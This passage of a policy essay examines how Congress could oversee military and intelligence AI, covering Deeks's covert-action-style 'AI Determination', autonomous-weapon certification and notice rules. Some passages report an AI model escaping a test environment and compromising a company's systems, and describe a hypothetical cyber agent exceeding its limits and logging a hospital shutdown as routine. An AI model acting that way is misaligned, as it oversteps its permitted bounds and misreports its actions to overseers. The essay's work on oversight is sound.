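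Even a sound certificate would leave out how errors are distributed. If 1,000 drones each have an independent 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong target, about ten will. If they all run the same software and meet the same unfamiliar decoy, there may instead be a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 attack the wrong target at once. The average number of errors is the same, but most people would consider the second case much worse. It is also less likely with human operators, because a thousand people are unlikely to all make the same mistake at the same time.

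The error rate will also change once an enemy learns how the weapon chooses targets. The bill requires another notice when a modification to the weapon substantially changes its algorithms, its targets or the countermeasures it is likely to face. If the enemy changes its decoys but the department does not modify the weapon, no notice is due until the waiver comes up for renewal.

### Who in Congress could check it?

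The certificate would go to the armed services and appropriations committees. Their members are busy, and few are statisticians. Mike Rogers, who did not want detail on whether a person always approved strikes in Iran, would probably leave an annex of test data to his staff.

The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has the right expertise, since it tests weapons under realistic conditions. The Senate committee's draft would have the office check that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. But the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. S. 4113 gives the office no role, so the secretary could rely on tests run by the program that built the weapon, or by its manufacturer. The bill would give Congress only the "results" of the tests. Congress could ask its auditors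 at the Government Accountability Office to examine them, but the auditors would also need the raw data.

Elsewhere in the fiscal 2026 act, Congress asked for better ways to assess AI, but these will come late and may not cover the autonomous weapons at issue here. A Pentagon team has until June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to apply it to major systems. As Basumallik and colleagues explain, a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A new weapon with a few dozen trained operators would not qualify. NSPM-11 ordered standard testing methods on a faster schedule, within 120 days, but officials were to submit them to the White House.

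Committee staff could still catch some problems without outside help. They could count the trials and the errors, and ask whether the human operators had faced the same test as the weapon. The bill requires the notice to state where and when the military intends to use the weapon, so an aide could notice if a drone tested in an empty desert was going to a crowded port. But the aide might not see this until five days after the waiver took effect, when the military could already be using the drone.

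## Ashley Deeks's proposal to regulate national security AI like covert action

In 2023, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, proposed requiring the president to give signed approval for the riskiest AI tools of both the military and the intelligence agencies, and then to notify Congress. Her proposal is broader than Elissa Slotkin's bill, under which the secretary of defense would have to certify an autonomous weapon before waiving the ban on it.

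Deeks, who had recently worked as a lawyer at the National Security Council, modeled her proposal on the covert action finding. She set it out in a short article, *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks, 2023), and developed it in a 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*. Congress has not adopted it. According to *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), she still recommended it in a March 2026 lecture but expected Congress to keep taking small steps unless a major crisis forced a larger one.

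### The double black box

Deeks's "double black box" is an AI system inside a secret program. The outer box is secrecy, which prevents people without clearance from seeing what an agency is doing. The inner box is the AI system, because even its designers often cannot explain how it reached a particular result. Even an official with full clearance might not know why the software picked out one house and ignored the next.

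The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book, describes how AI makes government lawyers' work harder. A lawyer can ask an analyst what he considered, but cannot easily find this out from an algorithm. If a contractor trained the system, the lawyer may be unable to learn what data went into it, or whether the government could legally have collected that data. Lawyers had trouble with complicated technology before AI, too. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance.

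Members of Congress may not know which events to investigate. Summarizing Deeks's book in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) writes that they will not necessarily know whether an autonomous system contributed to civilian deaths or whether AI helped write an important intelligence report. The House members who wrote to Hegseth about the school in Minab were in this position.

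In a podcast interview also called *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein objected to Deeks that people are black boxes too and often give false explanations of their own decisions without knowing it. Deeks agreed, but answered that Congress can call in a cabinet secretary and keep asking questions until it gets something like the truth.

An AI system is in one respect easier to question than a cabinet secretary, because testers can give it the same case a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and see what alters the result. But only people with access to the system can do that, and Congress normally has none. For legislators, the outer box of secrecy may therefore be the bigger problem, and it is the one a notice rule can address.

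### What the president would sign

Deeks would start by defining the tools that need approval. In the 2023 article, she gives four examples of the highest-risk kind:

- tools that could start an armed conflict or the use of nuclear weapons on their own;
- tools that could start using physical force on their own;
- tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people;
- tools that could cause dangerous international tension if an adversary discovered them.

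She then condenses these into a general test, which would cover a tool if it carried a significant risk of killing people, or if a leak about it could foreseeably seriously harm America's diplomatic or military relations. Her wording closely follows two of the factors the covert action statute lists for judging whether a new undertaking is significant.

Before authorizing such a tool, the president would sign an "AI Determination", which would:

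1. briefly describe the tool;
2. determine that using it is necessary to promote national security;
3. identify the agency or agencies that may use it;
4. assess that its use would not violate the Constitution or US law;
5. conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The fifth statement requires more of a president than a finding does, since nobody has to weigh a covert action's risks against its benefits in writing. But a finding must support identifiable foreign policy objectives, and Deeks does not ask for the equivalent, so a determination could meet all five of her requirements without making clear what the tool is for. She also does not ask the president to state where the agency will use the tool, against whom, for how long, or how often the tool makes mistakes.

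The president would notify "certain congressional committees" of the determination, and would then have to keep them "fully and currently informed" about the tool. This would include significant failures, as with covert action, and significant changes in how the agency uses the tool.

Deeks also suggests a ban on using high-risk AI to influence American politics, public opinion or media. Existing law bans covert action intended to have such influence, but her ban would also cover uses of AI that were highly likely to have it. An agency that released a convincing fake video of a foreign leader could break Deeks's rule even if it only wanted to fool people abroad, because American news programs would probably show the video.

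According to Patel, Deeks's book also proposes requiring reports like those on risky cyber operations, and notice of certain AI decisions, similar to the notice required by the War Powers Resolution. She would also prohibit AI in nuclear command and control. That is a sensible change from the 2023 version, which apparently would have let a president sign a determination for a tool able to start a nuclear attack by itself.

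### Deeks's variants

Deeks treats much of the design as adjustable. If asking the president to sign were too slow or burdensome, cabinet-level officials could sign determinations for their own agencies and send them to the agencies' oversight committees. Congress could lengthen or shorten the list of covered tools. It could also write one statute for the Defense Department and another for the intelligence agencies, since they have different missions, legal powers and overseers.

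Deeks's Just Security essay *The Double Black Box*, written before the book came out, offers two ideas that do not depend on presidential approval. If Congress cannot agree on a full framework, it could simply require reports on national security AI. It could also create a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with a national security subcommittee and a permanent staff serving as an in-house think tank.

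Separate statutes would be easier to pass and to fit to existing committees, but no single statute would fully cover some tools. The military reportedly used the same commercial AI model for the Maduro raid that an intelligence agency might use to write reports. A joint committee could oversee a model's use across agencies, but it would add another committee when agencies already dispute which one they should inform about what.

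### Which tools would count?

Deeks's examples and her general test do not cover the same tools. The Maven system probably meets the test because it helps the military find targets to bomb. It is not among her examples, though, because it does not start using force on its own if a person approves each strike. Software that recommends people for prosecution is one of her examples, but it may not meet the test, since it need not threaten anyone's life or damage relations with another country.

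In the interview, Deeks said she thought of high-risk AI mainly as tools that can kill people or lead to their detention, a definition that would again include the prosecution software. Congress would have to choose which test to use. A test based on risk to life would cover Maven and many less dramatic systems, perhaps including software that plans supply convoys, while one based on autonomy would miss any tool with a person nominally in charge.

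The part of the test about foreign relations is broader still. Almost any spying on an important country could cause serious damage if it came out, whether or not AI was involved. Read literally, the test might require the president to sign off on a translation program because of the phone calls it was translating. Congress could avoid this by covering only risks that the AI adds, such as the risk that an agent will choose its own targets.

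General-purpose models also pose a difficulty, because their risk depends mostly on how people use them. An agency might buy a chatbot to summarize documents and a year later use it to help plan a raid. The software would be the same, so a rule that applied to tools might never require a signature. Deeks refers sometimes to high-risk tools and sometimes to high-risk uses, and a bill would work better if it applied to uses.

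Deeks's proposal would cover only uses of AI "not otherwise covered by existing reporting statutes", presumably to avoid duplicate notices. But the intelligence committees already have a general right to be informed of all intelligence activities, so an agency's lawyers could argue that the new law never applied to the agency. A bill would have to name the statutes that make a separate AI notice unnecessary.

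### What a signature is worth

Deeks would require the president's signature mainly because it makes the president directly responsible. Someone who has to attest that a tool's benefits outweigh its risks also has a reason to ask hard questions first. As with covert action findings, the signature requirement could work even if no legislator read the document.

Requiring the president's signature works best when signatures are rare. A president who signed three determinations a year might read each one, but with 300 the signature would become a formality. Even a careful president would depend on advisers. According to the Miller Center excerpt, staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert group that Congress created, interviewed officials at many levels who freely admitted they did not understand basic AI concepts. A president who signs on such officials' advice is accountable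 for the decision but may not have understood it.

Cabinet-level approval would reduce the burden but let the president deny knowing about a tool, as presidents could with covert action before 1974. In 2026, Responsible Statecraft quoted a critic of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's military AI bill who asked why Congress would pass a law that let an even lower official, an under secretary of defense, approve AI for lethal targeting. A cabinet secretary at least has Senate confirmation and may be known to the public. A reasonable compromise would require the president's signature for tools that can kill or attack without human approval and let secretaries sign for the rest.

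Deeks also expects the requirement to improve legal review inside the government. Several administrations have had lawyers from different agencies review draft findings together, and she thinks AI determinations would lead to similar joint reviews. This is one of her strongest arguments, because the legal opinions behind Bush's surveillance program had serious gaps that went uncorrected while only one lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel worked on them.

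But a legal conclusion about an AI system depends on choices that lawyers may never see. Deeks described an experiment in which Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers, in three groups, to write software that enforced a speed limit. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. Given the same driving records, the three groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets. The programmers had to decide, for example, whether three seconds of speeding counted and whether two offenses a few miles apart were one violation or two, even though a speed limit is much less vague than the laws of war.

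Lawyers would therefore have to be involved while engineers are still building or buying a tool, as Deeks recommends. A determination signed just before first use comes too late to involve them at that stage, but an agency that knows it will need one has a reason to consult its lawyers earlier.

### Procedure or substance

Deeks proposed a procedure because she thought it would be easier to agree on. People who disagree about whether the government should use AI to interfere in foreign elections, for example, might still agree that any such decision should be lawful and that someone should answer for it.

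That assumption looks weaker after members of both parties supported substantive limits in 2026. A Republican and two Democrats in the House introduced a bill to require human oversight or approval of any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill would also require commanders, for five years, to check AI-generated targets against a source that did not use AI. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. By early December, neither the bill, the ban, nor Deeks's procedure had become law.

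Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that new technology makes agencies more sophisticated and so harder for generalists in Congress and the courts to understand. In his account, the legal response has been to add procedural requirements, which slow agencies down without giving the public real control over them. An AI determination could easily become another such requirement. But it would be a single document, required for only a few tools if Congress kept the list short, so it would add little work.

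### Notice "within a short period"

Under the proposal in Deeks's 2023 article, the president would have to sign before an agency uses a tool but could notify the committees "within a short period of time" after signing. She does not say how long that is, or whether the agency must wait for the notice before using the tool. For covert action, ordinary notice must come before the operation begins.

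If Congress is notified only after an activity starts, members can't object beforehand, when the president could still cancel it without embarrassment. They also lose some influence over the decision itself, because a president who must notify the committees first has more reason to anticipate their questions. The meaning of "a short period" could also become as contentious as the meaning of "timely" did after Iran-Contra.

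Late notice to Congress does less harm for an AI system than for a raid. The raid on Maduro was over before members could have acted, but a targeting system may run for years, and a committee told a week late can still influence nearly all of that time. The exception is a tool that could do something irreversible in its first hours. Deeks worries that clashes between autonomous cyber tools could escalate into a war almost by accident, and notice a week later would be of little use in that case.

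But agencies normally spend months buying, testing and installing an AI system, so they rarely have a good reason to withhold notice until afterward. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2026 bill would require advance notice of novel uses by intelligence agencies. Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), would require the secretary of defense to notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before certain deployments. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could wait until 48 hours after the deployment started but would have to explain the delay. Deeks's scheme could adopt the same rule without changing anything else.

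### Patel's objections

Faiza Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, thinks reports to Congress on AI would be an improvement, but she doubts that the covert action model fits. Her main objection is that the model assumes separate, identifiable actions. But an AI system that helps command troops may run continuously, and Congress would have to specify which of its decisions or mistakes require notice.

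The contrast with covert action is less sharp than this suggests. Reagan's finding on Nicaragua covered years of operations by thousands of fighters, and Congress received notice of the program, not of each ambush. Surveillance under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is also continuous. The government targeted the communications of nearly 300,000 foreigners under that section in 2024, as Patel mentions, and the surveillance court periodically reviews the program's rules instead of issuing an order for each person.

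Congress could likewise require notice of the deployment rather than of individual outputs. The notice would state what the system may do, where, against whom, for how long, and which decisions a person must make. Officials would send another notice if they widened those limits or if the system exceeded them.

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, describes what such a document might contain, although he wants Congress to vote on it and focuses mostly on domestic uses such as criminal investigations. It would cover the system's design, safeguards and test results, who may operate it, and what they may and may not use it for. It would also list permitted modifications. For example, engineers could fix security flaws without asking again but could not adapt the system to a riskier purpose.

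O'Keefe focuses on the system rather than its separate decisions because a few AI systems could eventually do nearly all of a department's work. Soldiers and civil servants sometimes refuse illegal orders, but an AI system built to be perfectly obedient would not. The design of such a system could matter as much as the choice of department head, whom the Senate already has to confirm.

Gillibrand's bill shows how hard it is to write the rule. It would require officials to notify Congress of the mission, the setting, the intended targets or decisions, the tests, the safeguards and the people accountable, which is far more informative than Deeks's determination. But they would have to give this notice only before the first deployment of a "category" of AI application. One of the bill's categories is AI that supports lethal targeting, which the military has already deployed. Another covers AI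 in cyber operations, so officials could argue that once they have notified Congress of one cyber tool, they need not notify it of the next.

Better drafting also cannot entirely solve the problem that a program can change in important ways after it is approved. The committees that oversee covert action knew about the contras but missed the mining of the harbors, and they would have learned little about waterboarding from an order to detain terrorists. An AI system can change what it does much faster, and without any official deciding that it should.

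Patel also asks what information members would need. They might want the training data, the system's outputs, or simulations of how it behaves, but Patel doubts that they and their staffs have the expertise to evaluate any of it.

Rozenshtein put a similar question to Deeks in the interview. Congress can summon officials, he said, but the officials may not know why a system authorized one missile strike and not another. Deeks conceded that overseers probably cannot look directly inside the AI. She suggested that if members regularly asked for a system's explanation of its choices, agencies would have a reason to build systems that could give one. She also acknowledged that a system can invent a plausible explanation.

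Deeks also suggests that Congress could refuse to fund a system until it reached a required level of accuracy, which is a better idea. Members would not need to understand neural networks to do this, just as they do not need to understand metallurgy to ask how often a jet engine fails. They would still need trustworthy test results and someone able to spot a bad test.

O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office for that purpose, with majority staff, minority staff, and some nonpartisan experts. They would have security clearances, could run their own tests, and could let members try a prototype in a secure setting. Such an office could have helped Jay Rockefeller in 2003. The main difference from Deeks's joint committee is that the office would serve existing committees, which seems easier than creating a new one. Deeks has also suggested an expert board inside the executive branch,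 modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Patel supports that idea but says the existing board would need far more resources and a broader mission.

Patel would also involve the public by publishing unclassified summaries of agencies' annual lists of high-impact national security AI systems, which a 2024 presidential memorandum required. Congress already requires the government to review important surveillance court opinions for declassification, and the government has released some with parts blacked out. A similar approach could work for facial recognition or social media monitoring, where outside researchers know a lot about typical errors. It would do little for a secret cyber tool, because even a summary might warn the target.

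Deeks's proposal would not help if members of Congress did not want to scrutinize sensitive government AI. When Rozenshtein asked whether Congress would restrain military AI during a race with China, Deeks admitted that it might choose not to.

### Ninety days of an autonomous cyber agent

Deeks used autonomous cyber tools as a case study in the book, partly because she expected governments to adopt them early. She had written about them in a 2020 article, *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, where she warned that legislatures' efforts to hold governments to account for small, less visible operations already came late and were sometimes ineffective.

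Suppose the CIA spends 90 days disrupting companies that supply parts for a hostile country's missiles. It uses an AI agent to break into the companies' computers and alter orders so that the wrong parts arrive. The agent takes 4,000 actions a day, such as scanning a network, logging in or changing a record, which is about one every 22 seconds and 360,000 in all. The CIA intends to hide the American role, so this is a covert action and needs a finding. For comparison, assume that Deeks's law applies as well.

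| Day | Event | Covert action statute | Deeks's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The president approves the operation | Notice of the finding, normally before the start | Notice of the determination "within a short period" |
| 1 to 90 | 4,000 routine actions a day | No separate notice | No separate notice |
| 20 | The agent enters a port's network in an allied country to reach a supplier | Notice if this is a significant undertaking or change | Notice if this is a significant change in use |
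| 40 | The CIA replaces the AI model inside the agent with a newer one | Probably no notice | Unclear, because the use is the same |
| 55 | The agent shuts down a hospital's computers by mistake | Notice of a significant failure | Notice of a significant failure |
| 70 | The agent posts forged documents abroad, and American newspapers report them | Banned only if officials intended to influence Americans | Banned if influence on Americans was highly likely |

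The intelligence committees would receive the covert action notices, but the president could limit them to the Gang of Eight. The other committee members might then hear only about "cyber operations against weapons suppliers". Deeks does not say which committees would receive the notices she proposes, or whether the president could limit those notices to a few leaders. If her proposed law allowed a week's delay, the agent could take 28,000 actions before anyone in Congress knew it existed.

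The entry into the allied port's network is the hardest event for either system to handle, because both assume that an official decides on a significant step and can report it. The AI agent might enter the network overnight and leave within minutes. The CIA would find out when somebody read the logs, and only then could the president consider whether the step was significant.

Setting limits in advance would help. If the determination barred the agent from entering allied networks, the break-in would clearly be a failure that Congress should hear about. But an agent can exceed its limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

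Deeks's wording would not cover the new model on day 40. She would require notice of significant changes in a tool's use, and swapping the model does not change the use. But the swap could change the agent's behavior more than anything else in the 90 days, and the earlier test results would be for software the CIA was no longer running. A bill should also require notice of major changes to the tool itself.

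The result would be different if another agency ran the agent. If the NSA used the agent only to copy files, the agency would be collecting intelligence, which does not require a finding. Officials might brief only the Gang of Four, without the president signing anything. Deeks's proposal would add the most in this case, provided Congress wrote the law so that existing reporting duties did not displace it. If the military ran the agent to disrupt the suppliers, the cyber notice rules would probably apply, and notice would go to the defense committees instead.

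Even under both laws, the committees would learn little from the first notices beyond which agency was in charge, roughly what the tool was, and that the president considered the operation necessary and lawful. They might not learn how the agent chose its targets, how it had performed in tests, whether a person could stop it in time, or what it would do in untested situations.

They could ask for the logs, but reading a random sample would probably miss rare mistakes. Suppose one action in 10,000 was a serious mistake, or about 36 over the 90 days. An aide who read 1,000 actions chosen at random would have less than a 10 percent chance of finding any of them. Automated searches would do better if the staff knew what to search for.

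The committees would also depend on what the CIA itself had noticed. The CIA could report the hospital failure on day 55 only if it knew the agent had caused it. If the agent recorded its action as a routine change to a supplier's server, the CIA could keep Congress "fully and currently informed" of everything it knew without mentioning the hospital.

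## What notified members can do, and how notice could be made stronger

If the CIA learned that its AI agent had shut down a hospital and told Congress, the notified members could not order the agent switched off. They could complain, investigate, hold up appointments, refuse funding or, as a last resort, tell the public. Objections from Congress have changed a few covert actions, but most of these methods are slow and need a majority. The Supreme Court ruled out a simple congressional veto in 1983, but Congress has other lawful ways to strengthen notice.

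### The levers

| Lever | Who can use it | How fast it works | A documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private protest | Any member who knows of the action | The same day | Edward Boland's letter about blocked briefings on Nicaragua, under Carter |
| Telling the full committee | The Gang of Eight, according to the sponsors of the 1980 law | Days | None known |
| Hearings and subpoenas | The chair, or a committee majority | Weeks, or years if a witness resists | The 2007 subpoena over the CIA's destroyed interrogation tapes |
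| Blocking nominees | A Senate majority; one senator can cause delay | Weeks, if a post is vacant | John Brennan's nomination to run the CIA, 2013 |
| Refusing or limiting money | A majority in either chamber to refuse it; a new law to ban or cap it | Usually months | The 1971 limit on spending in Laos |
| Disclosing classified information | A committee majority, then the full chamber if the president objects | A week or more | A House committee's memo on FBI surveillance, 2018 |

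A member can protest privately without anyone's help and without exposing the operation, but such protests have had mixed results. After Carter approved covert aid to moderates in Nicaragua in 1979, his administration refused to brief the committees on what the CIA was doing with it. Boland wrote an angry letter, and the CIA's director got the White House to allow the briefings. But when Senator William Fulbright wrote to Kennedy in 1961 to argue against invading Cuba, Kennedy heard him out at a meeting and went ahead with the invasion.

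Members of the Gang of Eight could also involve the rest of the intelligence committees, but in 2013 Erwin still listed as an open question whether they had ever done so.

Subpoenas work best on officials who don't want to fight them. When the House Intelligence Committee subpoenaed Jose Rodriguez, who had ordered the destruction of the CIA's interrogation tapes, he refused to testify without immunity, and the committee did not make him appear as scheduled. Enforcing a subpoena in court can take longer than the operation under review. Another House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not question him until June 2021.

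Nominations give senators leverage because the president wants nominees confirmed by a certain date. In February 2013, the day before Brennan's confirmation hearing, President Obama agreed to let the Senate Intelligence Committee see legal opinions its members had long requested on killing American terrorism suspects abroad. But a minority on the committee has little of this leverage. In July 2026, the committee advanced Jay Clayton's nomination for director of national intelligence despite Democratic opposition, according to CBS News' *Senate committee advances Jay Clayton's nomination for intelligence chief over Democrats' opposition* (2026).

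Cutting off money is the most powerful way to stop a covert action, as Congress showed over Angola and Nicaragua, but the members who know about an operation do not control its funding. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in 2018 that the intelligence committees authorize spending while other committees appropriate it. A member who loses in committee can propose an amendment on the floor, but according to the CIA history, nearly every amendment to restrict a covert action has failed without the intelligence committee's support. Other members usually defer to the committee because it has the information.

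### Making a secret public

The 1976 resolution that created the Senate intelligence committee also set out how the committee can release classified information. The committee votes to disclose and tells the president, who has five days to object personally and in writing. If he does, the committee can take the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and decides.

The House has a similar rule. Its intelligence committee used it in 2018 to release a memo criticizing the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to Trump's campaign. Trump willingly approved the release, so the case did not test the rule. The closest test came in late 1975, before either rule existed, when the Church Committee wanted to publish its report on assassination plots and President Ford objected. The committee took the matter to a secret session of the Senate and published the report after the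 Senate did not vote to stop it.

A single member can also reveal a secret on the Senate or House floor, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say there. In 1970, Senator Fulbright apparently learned of the CIA's propaganda campaign against Salvador Allende. CIA director Richard Helms recalled him threatening to "get up on the Senate floor and blow the operation". The CIA continued to work against Allende, and Fulbright did not carry out the threat.

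Disclosure is a poor way to limit an operation, because it usually ends the operation and may expose people who helped. A member who thinks an AI cyber agent needs tighter limits would probably not want to reveal the agent to its targets. Colleagues can also expel a member who breaks the rules by disclosing, and the disclosure would give future presidents a better excuse for telling Congress less.

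### Covert actions that changed after objections

The best-documented case is Panama. In spring 1988, Reagan signed two findings to help opponents of Manuel Noriega, the country's military ruler, and the Senate Intelligence Committee supported both. A third finding authorized the CIA to work with discontented Panamanian officers to remove Noriega, by force if necessary. It prohibited helping with an assassination but recognized that the operation might end in his death.

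The committee voted 13 to 1 to have its chair, David Boren, ask Reagan to withdraw the third finding. Administration officials thought the committee was overreacting, but they promised to warn Noriega, whom they were trying to overthrow, if they learned that their Panamanian partners planned to assassinate him. The committee also cut funding for the work with the officers.

In 1989, the new president, George H. W. Bush, wrote to the committee that the promise no longer applied, and the committee replied that it had never meant to require such warnings. That October, a group of officers tried and failed to overthrow Noriega, who had them executed. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, said on television that the committee's opposition had kept the administration from doing more. Boren said the committee had provided all the money and authority requested, which Scowcroft denied.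 Scowcroft had a point about the earlier restrictions, but the committee can hardly have caused the October failure, since the plotters had turned down the CIA's help.

The size of the vote probably mattered in Panama. Thirteen votes on a committee of fifteen had to include several from Reagan's own party, so he could not dismiss the letter as partisan.

The evidence for a case in Suriname is thinner. Smith's *The Paper Trail* mentions a June 1983 newspaper report that Congress had rebuffed Reagan's attempt to use the CIA to topple the country's ruler, Desi Bouterse. If the report was right, the plan was dropped entirely, which would make Suriname a clearer success than Panama.

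Senators who knew about the CIA's operation in Laos were slow to object. From 1962, the agency armed and directed forces fighting the country's communists, including about 40,000 tribesmen, and over the years it told more than 50 senators. Congress limited spending there only in 1971, when the public had turned against the Vietnam War, though the senators had learned little new about the operation. Senator Stuart Symington, who had known about it for years and had once supported it, then publicly denounced it as "a secret war". The CIA's overseers in Congress decided it was time to get out, and the agency left after the 1973 peace agreements.

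Britt Snider, the former CIA inspector general who wrote the agency's history, concludes that when the committees remain opposed after discussing their concerns, "most administrations will back off". He adds that this has not happened often. These claims are hard to check, because a plan dropped after a closed briefing may still be secret, and so may one that went ahead over the committee's objections. The CIA also tries to design its proposals to avoid likely complaints, so some of the effect of notice would not show up in votes or letters.

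### What the 2026 elections change

From January 2027, Democrats will be able to use the powers that require a majority. Jim Himes, who learned of the June 2025 attack on Iran from Twitter, will chair the House Intelligence Committee. He plans to investigate the firing of intelligence officers, the administration's dealings with contractors, and covert efforts overseas, according to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026).

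Most House chairs can issue subpoenas on their own. Most Senate committees require the senior minority member's agreement or a vote, though they can change these rules in January, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate* explains. The administration has signaled that it may resist. White House counsel Will Scharf wrote on November 9 to Robert Garcia, who is expected to chair the House Oversight Committee, that the administration would not be "cowed by unlawful process". Garcia replied that the committee "will not be deterred", according to Skinner (2026), in *House Oversight Committee takes stand against Trump*.

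Senate Democrats will also run confirmation hearings for the heads of the security agencies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats’ midterm sweep puts CISA cuts, intelligence disputes under scrutiny*). Before voting, they could ask nominees to promise fuller notice about AI. Such a promise is not binding, but a senator can quote it later.

The new majorities will also be able to use funding as leverage, but the first full-year budget they write won't take effect until October 1, 2027. Either chamber can refuse to pass a spending bill, but doing so could close much of the government, and few members will want to risk that over one program. Democrats would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to ban an operation outright.

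The notice rules themselves will not change, so Himes will not be able to forbid anything he hears about.

### Why Congress cannot give a committee a veto

Congress used to write vetoes for itself into many laws. One allowed either chamber to overrule the attorney general when he let a foreigner stay in the country. Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. In December 1975, the House passed a resolution reversing the suspensions for Chadha and five others. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, nobody had printed the resolution or given it to members before they voted.

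Chadha won his case, *INS v. Chadha*, in 1983. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, including Chadha and the attorney general. Under the Constitution, Congress can do that only by making a law, which both chambers must pass and send to the president, who can veto it. The House had acted alone and had not sent its decision to the president.

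Burger allowed exceptions where the Constitution expressly lets one chamber act alone. According to the extract on Open Casebook, there are only four: the House can impeach officials, and the Senate can try them, confirm appointments and approve treaties. Senators can therefore reject a nominee for CIA director but not a covert action.

Justice Byron White argued in dissent that modern government needs more flexibility, according to Teaching American History's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha*. Congress gives agencies enormous power, and he saw the veto as a way to keep some control over how they used it. His argument is strong for covert action and AI, where the executive branch moves quickly and Congress rarely passes detailed laws. But Burger answered White that even a useful invention such as the veto has to comply with the Constitution.

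A veto for the intelligence committees would be even harder to defend than the one-house veto in *Chadha*, since a committee is only part of a chamber. Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Chadha should win but wrote that he would hesitate to find every legislative veto unconstitutional on the basis of one unusual case. No other justice joined his opinion.

The Court removed only the veto from the immigration law. The attorney general still had to report each decision to Congress and wait for a set period, during which Congress could pass a bill to stop him. Burger found this workable and noted that the Court had approved a similar arrangement in 1941. Congress can therefore require officials to report a decision and wait before carrying it out, but it can stop them only by passing a law or by having already written limits into one.

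### Waiting periods and the example of arms sales

Foreign arms sales are the best-known case of a report-and-wait rule. Before a large sale, the president must notify Congress and usually wait 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and some other close allies. Congress could once block a sale by a vote of both chambers without the president's signature. After *Chadha*, it changed the law in 1986 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

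A president therefore needs only 34 senators to protect a sale. That spring, both chambers voted by large margins to stop Reagan from selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Reagan dropped Stinger antiaircraft missiles from the package and vetoed the resolution. The Senate's 66 to 34 vote to override the veto fell one short, and the sale went ahead without the Stingers.

The president can skip the wait by declaring an emergency. In May 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared one for 22 sales worth about $8 billion, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Critics doubted there was an emergency because much of the equipment would take many months to deliver. Congress passed three resolutions of disapproval, but Trump vetoed them all, and the Senate fell well short of overriding him.

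Much of the bargaining happens before formal notice, when the State Department shows planned sales to the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees and usually tries to settle their objections. This is only a custom, and administrations sometimes go ahead anyway. But it works partly because the formal rule lets members threaten to fight a sale.

A waiting period for covert action or secret AI would be weaker than the one for arms sales. Notices of arms sales are normally public, so human rights groups, manufacturers and foreign governments can lobby. For a secret AI tool, only the notified members would know there was anything to oppose. They would also have trouble getting a resolution passed because, according to the CIA history, the chambers have never used a secret session to debate public legislation.

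Two or three weeks' notice would let members read the test results, question officials and complain to the president before anything irreversible happened, though it would also cause delay. An emergency waiver would reduce the delay, but it should expire after perhaps 30 days so that officials who had called something urgent would still have to go through the normal process.

### No notice, no money

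Congress could also forbid agencies from spending money on an action until they had given notice. Existing law bars spending on a covert action without a finding, so for covert action Congress would need to add only a few words to that law. The change would give agency lawyers and budget officers, who may have no opinion on the operation itself, a reason to ask whether anyone had told Congress.

Congress has made funding depend on advance notice before. A spending law for 2014 barred the Defense Department from using money to transfer prisoners from Guantánamo Bay unless it notified Congress at least 30 days ahead. That May, the Obama administration exchanged five Taliban prisoners held there for Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier captured by the Taliban, and notified Congress only as the transfer took place. Officials said that waiting could have endangered Bergdahl and that the president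 had constitutional authority to protect him.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the department had broken the law by spending $988,400 on the transfer. The auditors only had to check whether the department had given 30 days' notice, not judge whether the exchange was wise or the notice "timely". But the finding came after Bergdahl was home, and nobody was prosecuted.

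The bar on spending also works only if the accounting can link money to the unreported use. An agency that already pays for an AI model may spend almost nothing extra to use it in a riskier way, so Congress would have to ban the unreported use itself as well as spending on it.

### Authority that runs out

Under most of these reforms, Congress must still pass a law to stop a program. If the program's legal authority has an expiry date, it ends unless both chambers vote to renew it and the president signs the renewal, so either chamber can end the program by not voting to renew it. This is lawful under *Chadha* because the time limit is part of the original statute.

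Covert action has no such rule. When Reagan sent Stinger missiles to the Afghan guerrillas in 1986, he relied on a finding that Carter had signed more than six years earlier, when the plan was to hide the American role by supplying Soviet weapons. The Senate committee began reviewing every covert action quarterly after Iran-Contra, but a review does not by itself end a covert action.

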